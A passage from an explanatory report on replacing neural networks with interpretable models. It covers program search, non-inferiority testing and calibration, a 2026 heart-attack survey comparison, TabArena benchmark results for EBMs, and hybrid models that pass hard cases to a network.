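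PySR changes formulas at random, whereas a language model proposes changes that resemble code people have written, so fewer of them are useless. FunSearch produced a short function for packing items into bins as they arrive, which used fewer bins than the standard rules. AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, extended the method to longer programs and found a scheduling rule that Google uses in its data centres.

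A developer looking for a program to replace a network can score each candidate by its error on real outcomes, its agreement with the network, or both. The advantage of agreement is that the network can label unlimited inputs. LLM-SR (Shojaee et al., 2024) applies this kind of program search to scientific formulas. A language model writes an equation as a short program with unspecified constants, and a numerical optimizer fits them to the data.

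These searches may try many thousands of programs, so the best score is partly luck, and the developer needs fresh data to measure the top-scoring program's accuracy. The programs also tend to accumulate special cases that raise the score slightly. Unless the scoring program penalizes length, the search can end with code that is open to inspection but too long to read easily.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts a program from a trained network without using a language model. It starts with a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory as a list of numbers. After the network is trained on an exact task, such as adding two binary numbers digit by digit, these numbers often cluster around a regular grid of points. MIPS finds the grid and replaces each point with whole numbers. It then records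 how every input changes them, searches for a short formula that reproduces the changes, and writes the result as Python code. In the addition example, the memory only needs to hold the digit to carry.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which had to write the code from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Language models have improved greatly since then and would probably solve many more of these tasks. MIPS could still be useful when a network has learned a rule that nobody knows how to describe. But MIPS was tested on very small networks and tasks with exact answers, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on noisy loan records to arrange its memory on a regular grid.

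## Measuring the accuracy cost of a replacement

Once a simple model is finished, the developer has to measure how much less accurately it predicts new cases than the network does. The loss is often only one or two percentage points, so a careless comparison can hide a real loss or suggest a false one. The safest order is to give both models the same data and tuning effort, then set the largest acceptable loss before using the test set. The developer then checks calibration and how both models perform on subgroups and later data.

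### Same data, same effort

Both models should be trained, tuned and tested on the same rows, with access to the same features. Suppose a network uses 200 features and a scorecard uses ten. If the training algorithm picked those ten from all 200, the gap in accuracy comes from using a short scorecard. If the developer gave the algorithm only ten features, part of the gap comes from missing information. A second network trained on the same ten features would show how large that part is.

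The test rows must not influence training. If one patient has several records, they should all go in either the training set or the test set, because a model can otherwise match a test record to a patient in the training data. Any step that learns from data, such as filling in missing values or choosing columns, should use only the training rows.

Most models also have settings to tune, such as the number of leaves in a tree or the number of layers in a network. A team that spends weeks tuning the network but runs a tree algorithm once with its default settings will overstate the accuracy cost, while neglecting the network will understate it. A reasonable rule is to try the same number of settings for each model, compare the results on a separate validation set, and use the test set once.

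### Choosing a margin

A replacement can be acceptable even if it performs slightly worse than the network. Medical researchers who compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one set a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss they would accept, before they see the results. To apply this to models, let $d$ be the simple model's performance minus the network's. A non-inferiority test checks whether the whole confidence interval for $d$ lies above $-\Delta$, which rules out an unacceptable loss. An equivalence test also checks whether the interval lies below $+\Delta$, which rules out a large gain. Non-inferiority is enough for a replacement, because a large gain is no reason to reject the simple model.

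Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking what smallest difference would justify rejecting the new option. This margin depends on the use, and published values vary widely. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI systems through standardized records, allows a loss of 0.05 AUROC, partly because narrower margins require far more data. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.005 requires about a hundred times as many cases as a margin of 0.05.

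The margin can also depend on the network's performance. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) required each simple model to keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. If the original's AUROC is 0.64, the replacement has to reach $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0.626$.

Axelsson warns about chaining such comparisons. If an additive model is slightly worse than the network, and a scorecard is slightly worse than the additive model, both can pass their comparisons even though the scorecard is worse than the network by more than the allowed margin. Each comparison should therefore use the original network as the baseline.

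### Sampling error and paired predictions

A model's accuracy on a test set is only an estimate. If its true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent cases, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

for 80% accuracy on 1,000 cases, or about 1.3 percentage points. The measured accuracy will therefore fall between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of such samples.

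Suppose the network gets 810 of the 1,000 cases right and the simple model gets 800. If each model had its own sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, which is larger than the difference. But if both models predict the same cases, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and largely cancels out. Only the cases where exactly one model is right affect the difference. If the network alone is right on 30 cases and the simple model alone on 20, then

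$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{(30 + 20) - (30 - 20)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points. The loss is one point, and with 95% confidence it is at most $1 + 1.645 \times 0.7 \approx 2.2$ points. The simple model passes with a margin of three points. With two separate samples, the upper limit would be 3.9 points and the model would fail. The more often the two models agree, the more pairing helps. DeLong's test applies the same idea to the difference between two AUROCs.

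An ordinary significance test on these numbers would find no difference, since the one-point loss is only 1.4 standard errors. That doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the loss could still be two points. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 made this mistake, claiming equivalence merely because a test for a difference was not significant.

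These formulas assume independent cases. If the 1,000 records come from 100 patients with ten records each, and a model tends to get all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the test set contains little more information than 100 independent cases. The standard error of the accuracy could then be as high as four points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a paired non-inferiority test that treats each patient's records as one unit, which avoids understating this uncertainty.

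### Calibration and decisions

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women with an extremely high risk would then appear safe.

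Different measures of calibration detect different faults. The ratio of observed to expected cases shows whether the predicted risks are too low or too high overall. On 894 new patients, the ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too spread out (below 1) or too close together (above 1). The expected calibration error groups people by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed rates. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk, because a model's predictions can be too high in one range and too low in another.

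A developer can also compare the decisions that would follow from each model. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the chosen risk threshold $t$:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary operations count as much as one correctly treated cancer. The ovarian model flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours, which gives a net benefit of $0.463 - 0.183/9 \approx 0.44$. Giving every patient the more extensive surgery would have a net benefit of about 0.43. If a network and a scorecard have the same net benefit at the thresholds that doctors use, a small difference in AUROC matters little in practice.

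When an outcome is rare, developers often rebalance the training data, for example by duplicating positive cases or discarding negative ones until the two are equally common. This unintentionally damages calibration, because the model then overestimates the risk. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested three rebalancing methods on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. None improved the AUROC, and calibration generally got worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found less harm from one of these methods, SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases. In large collections of trees, SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly, whereas randomly discarding negative cases harmed it seriously when positives were very rare.

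### The 2026 heart-attack screening study

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used the 2022 edition of an American telephone health survey. Of its 442,067 respondents, 5.7% said a doctor had told them they'd had a heart attack, and the study tested how well ten models could identify these people from their other answers. They split the data five times into training, validation and test sets, and tuned most models with 15 to 30 attempts each. They used the two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, without tuning, as their developers intend.

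Two of the 39 features, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, leaked information about the outcome, because both often result from the same illness as the heart attack or from its treatment. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, and all ten models then scored within 0.0045 of one another.

| Model | AUROC, all 39 features | AUROC, leaking features removed | AUROC, 15 self-reported features |
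|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFN | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The EBM's AUC was 0.0002 lower than the neural network's and 0.0010 lower than TabICL's. It passed the non-inferiority test against all nine alternatives with a margin of 0.005. That margin allows the EBM to put at most five more pairs per 1,000 in the wrong order than the alternative does, where each pair is one person with a past heart attack and one without.

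With the leaking features removed, the EBM was also equivalent to eight of the nine. It beat the ninth, TabPFN, by 0.0042 on the split used for testing, with a confidence interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053. The interval extends past the 0.005 margin, so the test could not rule out that the EBM was better by more than that. TabPFN was at a disadvantage because it received samples of 10,000 rows, while TabICL received all 265,240 training rows.

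Bin Tareaf and colleagues fixed the margin in version-controlled files before the full run, though not in a public registry. They justified it as smaller than any plausibly meaningful difference, about a tenth of the leakage effect, and similar to the variation between splits. Only the first reason concerns what a loss would mean for patients, and they didn't derive the margin from missed cases. Still, the margin is stricter than the 90% rule for the transplant models, which would have allowed a loss of 0.034 here.

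Logistic regression scored only 0.0035 below TabICL, so the result doesn't depend on a special strength of the EBM. The survey answers seem to contain little information about heart attacks that a weighted sum can't use.

The EBM scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds. TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 13 milliseconds per person, because it has to process the training table as well as the new rows. The ordinary neural network only has to process the new rows. The team used the default settings, so tuning them could probably narrow the gap.

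#### Calibration and the gap between women and men

Most models were poorly calibrated at first. Because heart attacks were rare, the team had given positive cases more weight when training every model except the foundation models. The weighted models had expected calibration errors of 0.23 to 0.29, which is large when the true rate is under 6%. The foundation models' error was 0.01. Fitting a rising step function from predicted to observed risk on the validation set reduced every model's error to 0.005 or less. Retraining the EBM without the weights instead worked even better, with an error of 0.003. This solution is also neater for a readable model, because its contributions then add up to the actual risk without a final correction.

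The team chose a threshold that would detect about 85% of past heart attacks. At this threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Averaged over the five splits, the gap between men and women was 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost. The models also flagged many people who had not had a heart attack. Based on the EBM's figures, only about one in seven of the people it flagged had had one.

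The team tried to reduce the gap by editing the EBM. Deleting the curve for sex and every pair term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, since other answers are related to sex too. Also adding a suitable constant to each sex's score reduced it to 1.0 point. The edited model correctly cleared 66.4% of people without a heart attack, down from 67.9%, which added roughly 1,250 false alarms in the test set. The edit also widened the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was right, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

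Editing was no more effective than ordinary methods. Giving women and men separate thresholds reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost. Adding a constant to one group's scores is equivalent to changing its threshold. The advantage of editing is that a reviewer can see which terms someone changed and reverse the changes.

#### The frozen test on 2023 data

The team then applied the unchanged 2022 models and thresholds to 430,755 respondents from the 2023 survey, using the 34 features that both surveys shared. Every model lost less than 0.002 AUROC. The EBM scored 0.8395, the neural network 0.8401 and TabICL 0.8411. At these thresholds, the models detected between 85.5% and 86.2% of heart attacks, close to the target.

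One year is a mild test, because the same agency asked similar questions of a similar population. Pigot and colleagues ran a harder test on records of 50,356 heart transplants. They trained on operations from 2000 to 2016 and tested on those from 2020 to 2022, after a change in the American rules for allocating hearts. The share of patients in intensive care before the operation had risen from 29.5% to 55.1%. Their method extracts the effects of individual features and pairs of features from a trained model, then uses the real outcomes to select and weight these effects. The result is a nomogram, a chart that converts each value into points.

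The 30-term nomogram derived from a neural network passed the 90% test. A ten-term version had a best estimate above 90%, but it failed because its confidence interval was too wide to rule out a value below 90%. This doesn't show that the ten-term version was too inaccurate.

#### What one survey cannot show

The heart-attack study identified people who had already survived a diagnosed heart attack, so it can't show how well any model predicts future attacks. Its answers came from one country and are mostly broad categories, such as age bands and yes/no diagnoses, which give a network little to learn from. A network might have an advantage with more detailed measurements. More tuning might also have helped the network a little, but a large gain seems unlikely because so many kinds of model scored almost the same. The team trained all the models itself, so the study didn't replace a network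 that was in use. Only tests on many data sets can show how typical the result is.

### How comparisons mislead

Leakage can distort a comparison in either direction. If an input column reveals the outcome, a one-split tree may match any network, and the replacement appears to lose no accuracy. If near-copies of test rows end up in the training data, flexible models benefit most because they can memorize them, and the simple model looks worse than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reviewed research on predicting civil wars and found leakage in every reviewed paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

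In 2024, Paul Iacobescu and others reported 99% accuracy in detecting heart disease using an earlier edition of the same health survey. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, found that the team had added artificial positive cases before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the training set contained points built from test cases. When Eltawil and colleagues repeated this error, gradient boosting was 95% accurate and logistic regression 85%. When they split the data first and balanced the training set by discarding negative cases, gradient boosting was 74% accurate and logistic regression 76%. In their *Reply to Eltawil et al* (Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues, 2026), the original team accepted that some numerical results were affected but disputed other parts of the criticism.

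Even the corrected accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because only about 8% of the respondents had heart disease. A model that always predicted "no" would be about 92% accurate, which is higher than any corrected model. When artificial cases were added only to the training set, boosting was 87% accurate and logistic regression 68%. These figures depend heavily on how often each model predicts "yes" and don't show which one ranks patients better. A more useful comparison would report the AUROC, calibration and the share of cases detected at a stated threshold.

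A replacement can look good only because the original network was weak. Pigot and colleagues' original models had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65, so a nomogram that keeps 90% of that performance may not be useful to a surgeon. On tabular data, matching the network is not enough if gradient-boosted trees clearly outperform it.

A team can also choose the margin after it sees the result. If the simple model loses 0.012 AUROC, the team can turn a failure into a success by setting the margin at 0.015. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9.2% of the non-inferiority trials registered in 2022 and 2023 had stated their margin at registration. Without a registered margin, later changes are hard to detect. A team can guard against this by publishing the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked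 Introspection* (2026) does in a study of language models. In the example with 1,000 paired cases, that margin is 2.2 points, and a hospital or lender can decide whether to accept it.

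## Accuracy cost on tabular data

The heart-attack survey in the last section is a single data set, and researchers have compared simple and complex models on hundreds of others. Reviews of clinical prediction and a large competition in social science found almost no advantage for complex models. But the main public benchmark for tabular data shows a clear advantage, which has grown since 2025 because tabular foundation models have improved. The accuracy lost by using a simple model depends on which data sets a study uses, which complex model it compares against and how it combines the results.

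### Comparisons that found little or no cost

In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and others reviewed 71 clinical studies comparing logistic regression with machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The average difference in AUROC was zero across the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning had an average advantage equivalent to raising an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Weak study design probably explains much of the reported advantage. In a later review of 152 studies that used machine learning for clinical prediction, Constanza Andaur Navarro and others (2021) judged 87% of the analyses to have a high risk of bias.

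The average difference of zero had a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logarithmic scale the reviewers used. Around an AUROC of 0.75, that corresponds to a range from 0.715 to 0.782, so an average difference of 0.03 in either direction was still possible. The review also predates tabular foundation models.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and others (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A regression with four predictors chosen by a researcher in the field did only slightly worse. So little of the variation was predictable that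 a complex model could not have improved much on the regression.

Loan default is more predictable, but a simple model can still lose little accuracy. The home-equity records from the FICO competition cover 10,459 applicants, of whom 52% fell behind on payments. Sparse decision trees from Rudin's group classify about 72% of them correctly, and published figures for boosted trees are only a percentage point or two higher. However, accuracy at one cut-off doesn't measure how well a model ranks applicants by risk, which lenders also need. A small tree gives many applicants the same risk, so it can't rank them any further.

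Sven Kruschel and others made the broadest comparison between generalized additive models (GAMs) and standard machine learning. They tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common models on 20 tabular data sets, with 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the trade-off, but note that the study covers only one family of interpretable models. The result applies to models that fit flexible curves, so a hospital can't rely on it to judge a five-line scorecard. Kruschel's team included a developer of IGANN, one of the seven GAMs, which learns its curves with small neural networks.

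### How TabArena compares models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating with new models and corrections. They started with 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier collections and kept 51. Two of the researchers checked the data sets by hand, removing duplicates, artificial data, pictures converted into tables and data sets with fewer than 500 training rows. They also removed data sets that need a special split between training and test data, for example because the model has to predict later records from earlier ones. The model predicts a category in 38 of the remaining data sets and a number in the other 13. The smallest data set has 748 rows and the largest has 150,000.

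The team tuned most models in the launch study with the same effort, testing one default configuration and 200 random ones by cross-validation within the training data. They repeated the outer split into training and test data 9 or 30 times, depending on the data set's size. Where possible, each model's developers, including the EBM's, helped choose its range of settings. Some organisers had developed competing neural networks and foundation models.

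The main results are for "tuned and ensembled" models, which are weighted averages of several configurations of one method. Averaging can make a readable model harder to read. An average of EBMs that predict a number is still an additive model, and its curves could be merged, though the result might contain very many pair terms. If the outcome is a category, an average of predicted probabilities no longer breaks down exactly into one contribution per feature. However, averaging makes little difference to the EBM's accuracy, as the figures below show.

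TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A beats B on a data set is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time. Elo counts a win by 0.001 AUROC the same as a win by 0.1, so it can't measure the accuracy cost. For that, Erickson and colleagues defined improvability. It is the percentage by which the best method on a data set reduces the error of the method in question:

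$$\text{Improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{lowest error of any method}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

The benchmark averages this percentage over all data sets. It measures error as 1 − AUROC for yes/no outcomes, root mean squared error (the typical size of the miss) for numerical outcomes, and, for outcomes with more than two categories, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability.

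### What the EBM loses on average

The table shows average improvability, where lower is better. The launch figures come from Erickson and colleagues, and the later ones from a leaderboard snapshot in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new foundation model. LimiX-2 is a foundation model used with its default settings, while the other models are tuned and ensembled. RealMLP is a neural network with carefully chosen training settings, and the standard network has a more ordinary design.

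| Model | Launch, 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026, categories only | October 2026, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | – | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| RealMLP | 6.4% | 15.1% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 8.3% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Standard neural network | 10.3% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 13.1% |
| EBM | 14.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 30.6% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

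An EBM using the single best configuration for each data set, rather than a weighted average of configurations, had an improvability of 21.2% in October 2026, compared with 22.2% with default settings. An EBM can therefore reach most of its accuracy without ensembling or much tuning.

How much a 20% reduction in error improves a model's AUROC depends on the starting point. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.900, its error is 0.100. A 20% reduction lowers the error to 0.080 and raises the AUROC to 0.920, so the better model puts 20 more pairs per 1,000 in the right order. The same reduction would raise an AUROC of 0.700 to 0.760, but would raise one of 0.990 only to 0.992. For numerical outcomes, the percentage applies to the typical prediction error. If an EBM explains 80% of the variation in house prices, a model with a typical error 16.4% smaller would explain 86%.

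No single model has the lowest error on every data set, and LimiX-2, the leading foundation model, falls 3.3% short of that ideal. Its errors are roughly 18% lower than the EBM's and 14% lower than LightGBM's, though these figures are approximate because averages of percentages don't convert exactly. Most of the gap between the EBM and LimiX-2 therefore remains with boosted trees too, so interpretability accounts for only the smaller part of it.

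How much accuracy an organisation loses also depends on which network it is replacing. In October 2026, the standard network was 1.4 points ahead of the EBM when both were tuned and ensembled. With default settings the EBM was ahead, at 22.2% against the network's 24.6% (lower is better). A team that trained an ordinary network a few years ago without much tuning may lose nothing by switching to an EBM, but a team that has just installed a current foundation model will probably lose some accuracy on most data sets.

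#### How far the frontier moved

The EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% because the best available error fell, not because the EBM got worse. At launch, the foundation model TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training rows, and RealMLP, TabM (another neural network) and LightGBM led the overall ranking. By October 2026, foundation models held the top 20 places and LightGBM was 25th. Judging from the figures for RealMLP and LightGBM, the lowest error per data set fell by about a tenth. Part of that fall is luck, because the leaderboard had grown from 44 entries to 99, and the lowest of 99 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 44.

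Elo ratings are harder to compare over time. The EBM's rating fell from 1,292 to 1,254 and LightGBM's from 1,532 to 1,411, mostly because they were compared with stronger models. Benchmarks also set their scales differently. TabArena sets an untuned random forest to 1,000, while BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, sets an untuned XGBoost, rated 1,209 on TabArena, to 1,000. Cheng and colleagues report a rating of 1,676 for TabAbax on one benchmark and 1,238 on the other, but we can't tell from the difference whether the model did worse.

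BeyondArena suggests that foundation models have a smaller lead under more difficult conditions. It includes data sets where the model has to predict later records or new groups, such as patients from a hospital that isn't in the training data. LightGBM's improvability there is 17.4%, about the same as on TabArena, but the best foundation model's is 7.8%, up from 3.3%. The published ranking doesn't include the EBM, so its accuracy loss under these conditions is unknown.

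### The cost on individual data sets

The 20% figure is an average, and results vary widely between data sets. The appendix to Erickson and colleagues' launch study lists every score, and the table below shows ten of the data sets. "Best other" is the best single method apart from the EBM. The first six rows show AUROC, where higher is better, and the last four show the typical prediction error, where lower is better.

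| Outcome to predict | Rows | Linear | EBM | Best other | Error reduction from EBM to best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit (the FICO data) | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Serious loan arrears | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 2% |
| Customer leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 7% |
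| Driver accepting a coupon | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Bankruptcy of a Polish company | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 47% |
| Food delivery time | 45,451 | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 1% |
| House price in Miami | 13,776 | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,711 | 22% |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 5.14 | 4.23 | 2.91 | 31% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 1,503 | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44% |

On the 30 data sets with yes/no outcomes, the EBM's median shortfall from the best other method was between 0.008 and 0.009 AUROC. The shortfall was at most 0.005 on 12 of them and between 0.040 and 0.045 on three. Logistic regression had a median shortfall of 0.022. These figures slightly overstate the shortfalls, because the best of 15 other methods on a data set scores highest partly by chance. The figures also date from 2025, and including the foundation models released since then would widen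 some of the gaps.

On the 13 data sets with numerical outcomes, the best other method's typical error was lower than that of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) by a median of about 13%. The EBM had the lowest error of any single method on one of the 13, a data set on medical insurance costs.

On the bank data, the EBM closes nine tenths of the gap between logistic regression and the best method, so most of what logistic regression misses must be curved effects or interactions between two features. The wing-section data come from wind-tunnel measurements of a physical process that depends on speed, angle, frequency and size together. There, the EBM's curves and pair terms remove most of the linear model's error, but a foundation model nearly halves the remaining error. Interactions among three or more features probably explain much of what the EBM misses.

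Some large gaps have other causes. The Amazon data set, one of the three with a shortfall of at least 0.040, records whether employees received access to a computer system. Every column holds categories, such as a manager's identity number. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method designed for such columns, scored 0.883. The EBM scored 0.842, lower than logistic regression at 0.851. Handling the categories better might recover some of this loss without a more complex model.

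TabArena provides little evidence about the smallest simple models. Its launch study included no scorecards, sparse trees or formulas. It included linear models, but these may be far too long to read on data with hundreds of columns. A tree with eight leaves could lose much more accuracy than the EBM on the same data, and a team has to measure that loss separately.

### Comparing simple models with each other

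Billa and colleagues tested more kinds of simple model, using 216 data sets from another public collection. They tested nine methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 with yes/no outcomes, with four methods in both groups. None of the 12 methods is a large network or a set of boosted trees, so the study can show how much accuracy depends on the choice of simple model, but not how much is lost by replacing a large network or boosted trees with one.

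For numerical outcomes, the choice of model matters a great deal. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group of PySR's one-line formulas, IGANN and a linear model with added squares and products of the features. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models came last. The EBM had better average ranks than PySR, but their scores did not differ significantly in a direct comparison.

PySR did especially well on small data sets and strongly curved relationships, but did relatively worse as the number of rows grew. Giving it more time didn't help. Its formulas stayed short even with plenty of data, so the rule for choosing among them was probably too strict to allow the longer formulas needed to capture finer patterns. A developer with many rows can choose a longer formula from PySR's list.

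The team also trained the models without one quarter of the outcome range and tested them on that quarter. The EBM, PySR and IGANN stayed at the top. Decision trees fell in the ranking, as expected, since they can't predict values beyond those in their leaves.

For yes/no outcomes, the EBM scored slightly higher than the others, and naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent, did badly. The other five methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues looked for a ranking by dividing the data sets according to size, number of features, class balance and how cleanly the classes separate. They then trained a random forest to predict from such properties which of two methods would score higher and by how much. Its predictions worked for most pairs of methods on numerical outcomes but for hardly any on yes/no outcomes. A developer with a yes/no problem therefore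 has to try several simple models.

If a tree, a logistic regression and an EBM do about equally well, the team can pick the one that its users find easiest to read. The sparse trees from GOSDT had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees and performed only slightly worse. This is consistent with the earlier finding that optimal trees beat greedy ones, because the ordinary trees in this study could be much larger. GOSDT took much longer to train than ordinary trees, and IGANN took longer still.

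### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. When outcomes are noisy, as with loan repayment, eviction or readmission, all models have similar accuracy. On physical measurements, a flexible model can keep improving after a simple one has stopped. The clinical reviews and the Fragile Families Challenge used almost only noisy outcomes, while TabArena mixes both kinds of data. TabArena's average of 20.6% would be lower if it included only credit and medical data with yes/no outcomes, and higher with more engineering data.

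The clinical studies also used different complex models, mostly random forests, support vector machines and small networks, often with about a thousand patients. Foundation models also draw on their training on other tables, which helps most when there are few records. The old conclusion that machine learning adds nothing to clinical prediction may therefore no longer hold for small clinical data sets, even though the original comparisons were sound. In the much larger heart-attack survey, however, two foundation models gave no meaningful improvement.

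Rankings also make small differences look large. In October 2026, LimiX-2 led the EBM by 694 Elo points, which implies that it would win on about 98% of data sets. But a win counts in full however small the margin, and on the loan-arrears data the best model in 2025 beat the EBM by only 0.002 AUROC. Rankings can also hide larger differences, since a model can lose 0.04 on a particular data set even when no model ranks significantly above another.

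Percentages can also exaggerate the accuracy cost. On an airline passenger survey in TabArena, the EBM has an AUROC of 0.986 and several other methods have 0.995. This gives an improvability of about 64%, although the EBM already ranks all but 14 in every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases correctly. A few nearly solved problems like this one raise the average. For a bank choosing a credit model, the absolute drop in performance on its own data is a better guide than any of these averages.

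The choice of model seems to matter more for numerical outcomes than for classification. A classification model that is somewhat wrong about a person's risk can still put them on the right side of the cut-off, so different models often make the same decisions. With a numerical outcome, every inaccuracy in a curve adds to the error. This fits the clear ranking of simple models for numerical outcomes in Billa and colleagues' study, and LightGBM's larger lead over the EBM on TabArena's numerical data.

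When predicting a yes/no outcome in credit or medicine from columns that are already meaningful, a reasonable first estimate is that an EBM will lose less than 0.01 AUROC compared with boosted trees or an ordinary neural network. For numerical outcomes with little noise, its typical error could plausibly be 10% to 40% larger than theirs. Both expected gaps are larger when the comparison is with a foundation model, by an amount that depends mainly on how small the data set is.

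### Hybrid models for the remaining gap

If the loss is too large, a team can keep the complex model for some of the cases. In a hybrid model, a simple model answers most inputs and passes the rest on. Let $c$ be the share of cases that the simple model answers. The hybrid's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{hybrid}} = c \times A_{\text{simple}} + (1 - c) \times A_{\text{network}}$$

where each accuracy refers only to the cases that the model in question handles. Suppose that a network is right 85% of the time and a tree 82% of the time. On the easiest 70% of cases the tree is right 90% of the time and the network 91%. If the tree answers those cases and the network answers the others, the hybrid is right 84.3% of the time. The accuracy cost falls from 3 points to 0.7, and seven people in ten get a decision that they can follow.

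The difficult part is deciding which cases to pass on. An obvious rule is to pass on those where the simple model is least certain, but uncertainty can have two causes. The tree may be missing a pattern that the network has learned, or the outcome may be unpredictable for both. Passing on a case helps only if the network does better on it. Consider a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Share of cases | Tree's error | Network's error |
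|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 39% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 10% |

The tree's overall error is 19.5% and the network's is 16.2%. Sending the cases in leaf C to the network reduces the overall error to 16.5%. Sending those in leaf B, where the tree's predictions are least certain, reduces it only to 19.2% and passes on more cases. A developer can include this tradeoff in training by adding a small penalty for each case sent to the network. If the penalty is equivalent to five percentage points of error, only the cases in leaf C are worth sending. The errors in the table must come from held-out data, because a network often makes almost no errors on the cases it was trained on.

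Tong Wang and Qihang Lin developed a rule-based version. Their algorithm learns one set of rules for "yes" and another for "no", and a case that matches neither set goes to the complex model. Training minimizes the overall error plus a penalty for the number of rules, minus a reward for the share of cases that the rules cover. Raising the reward produces a series of hybrids, from one that sends most cases to the complex model to one that sends almost none. A team can then choose a hybrid from this series as it would choose a formula from PySR's list.

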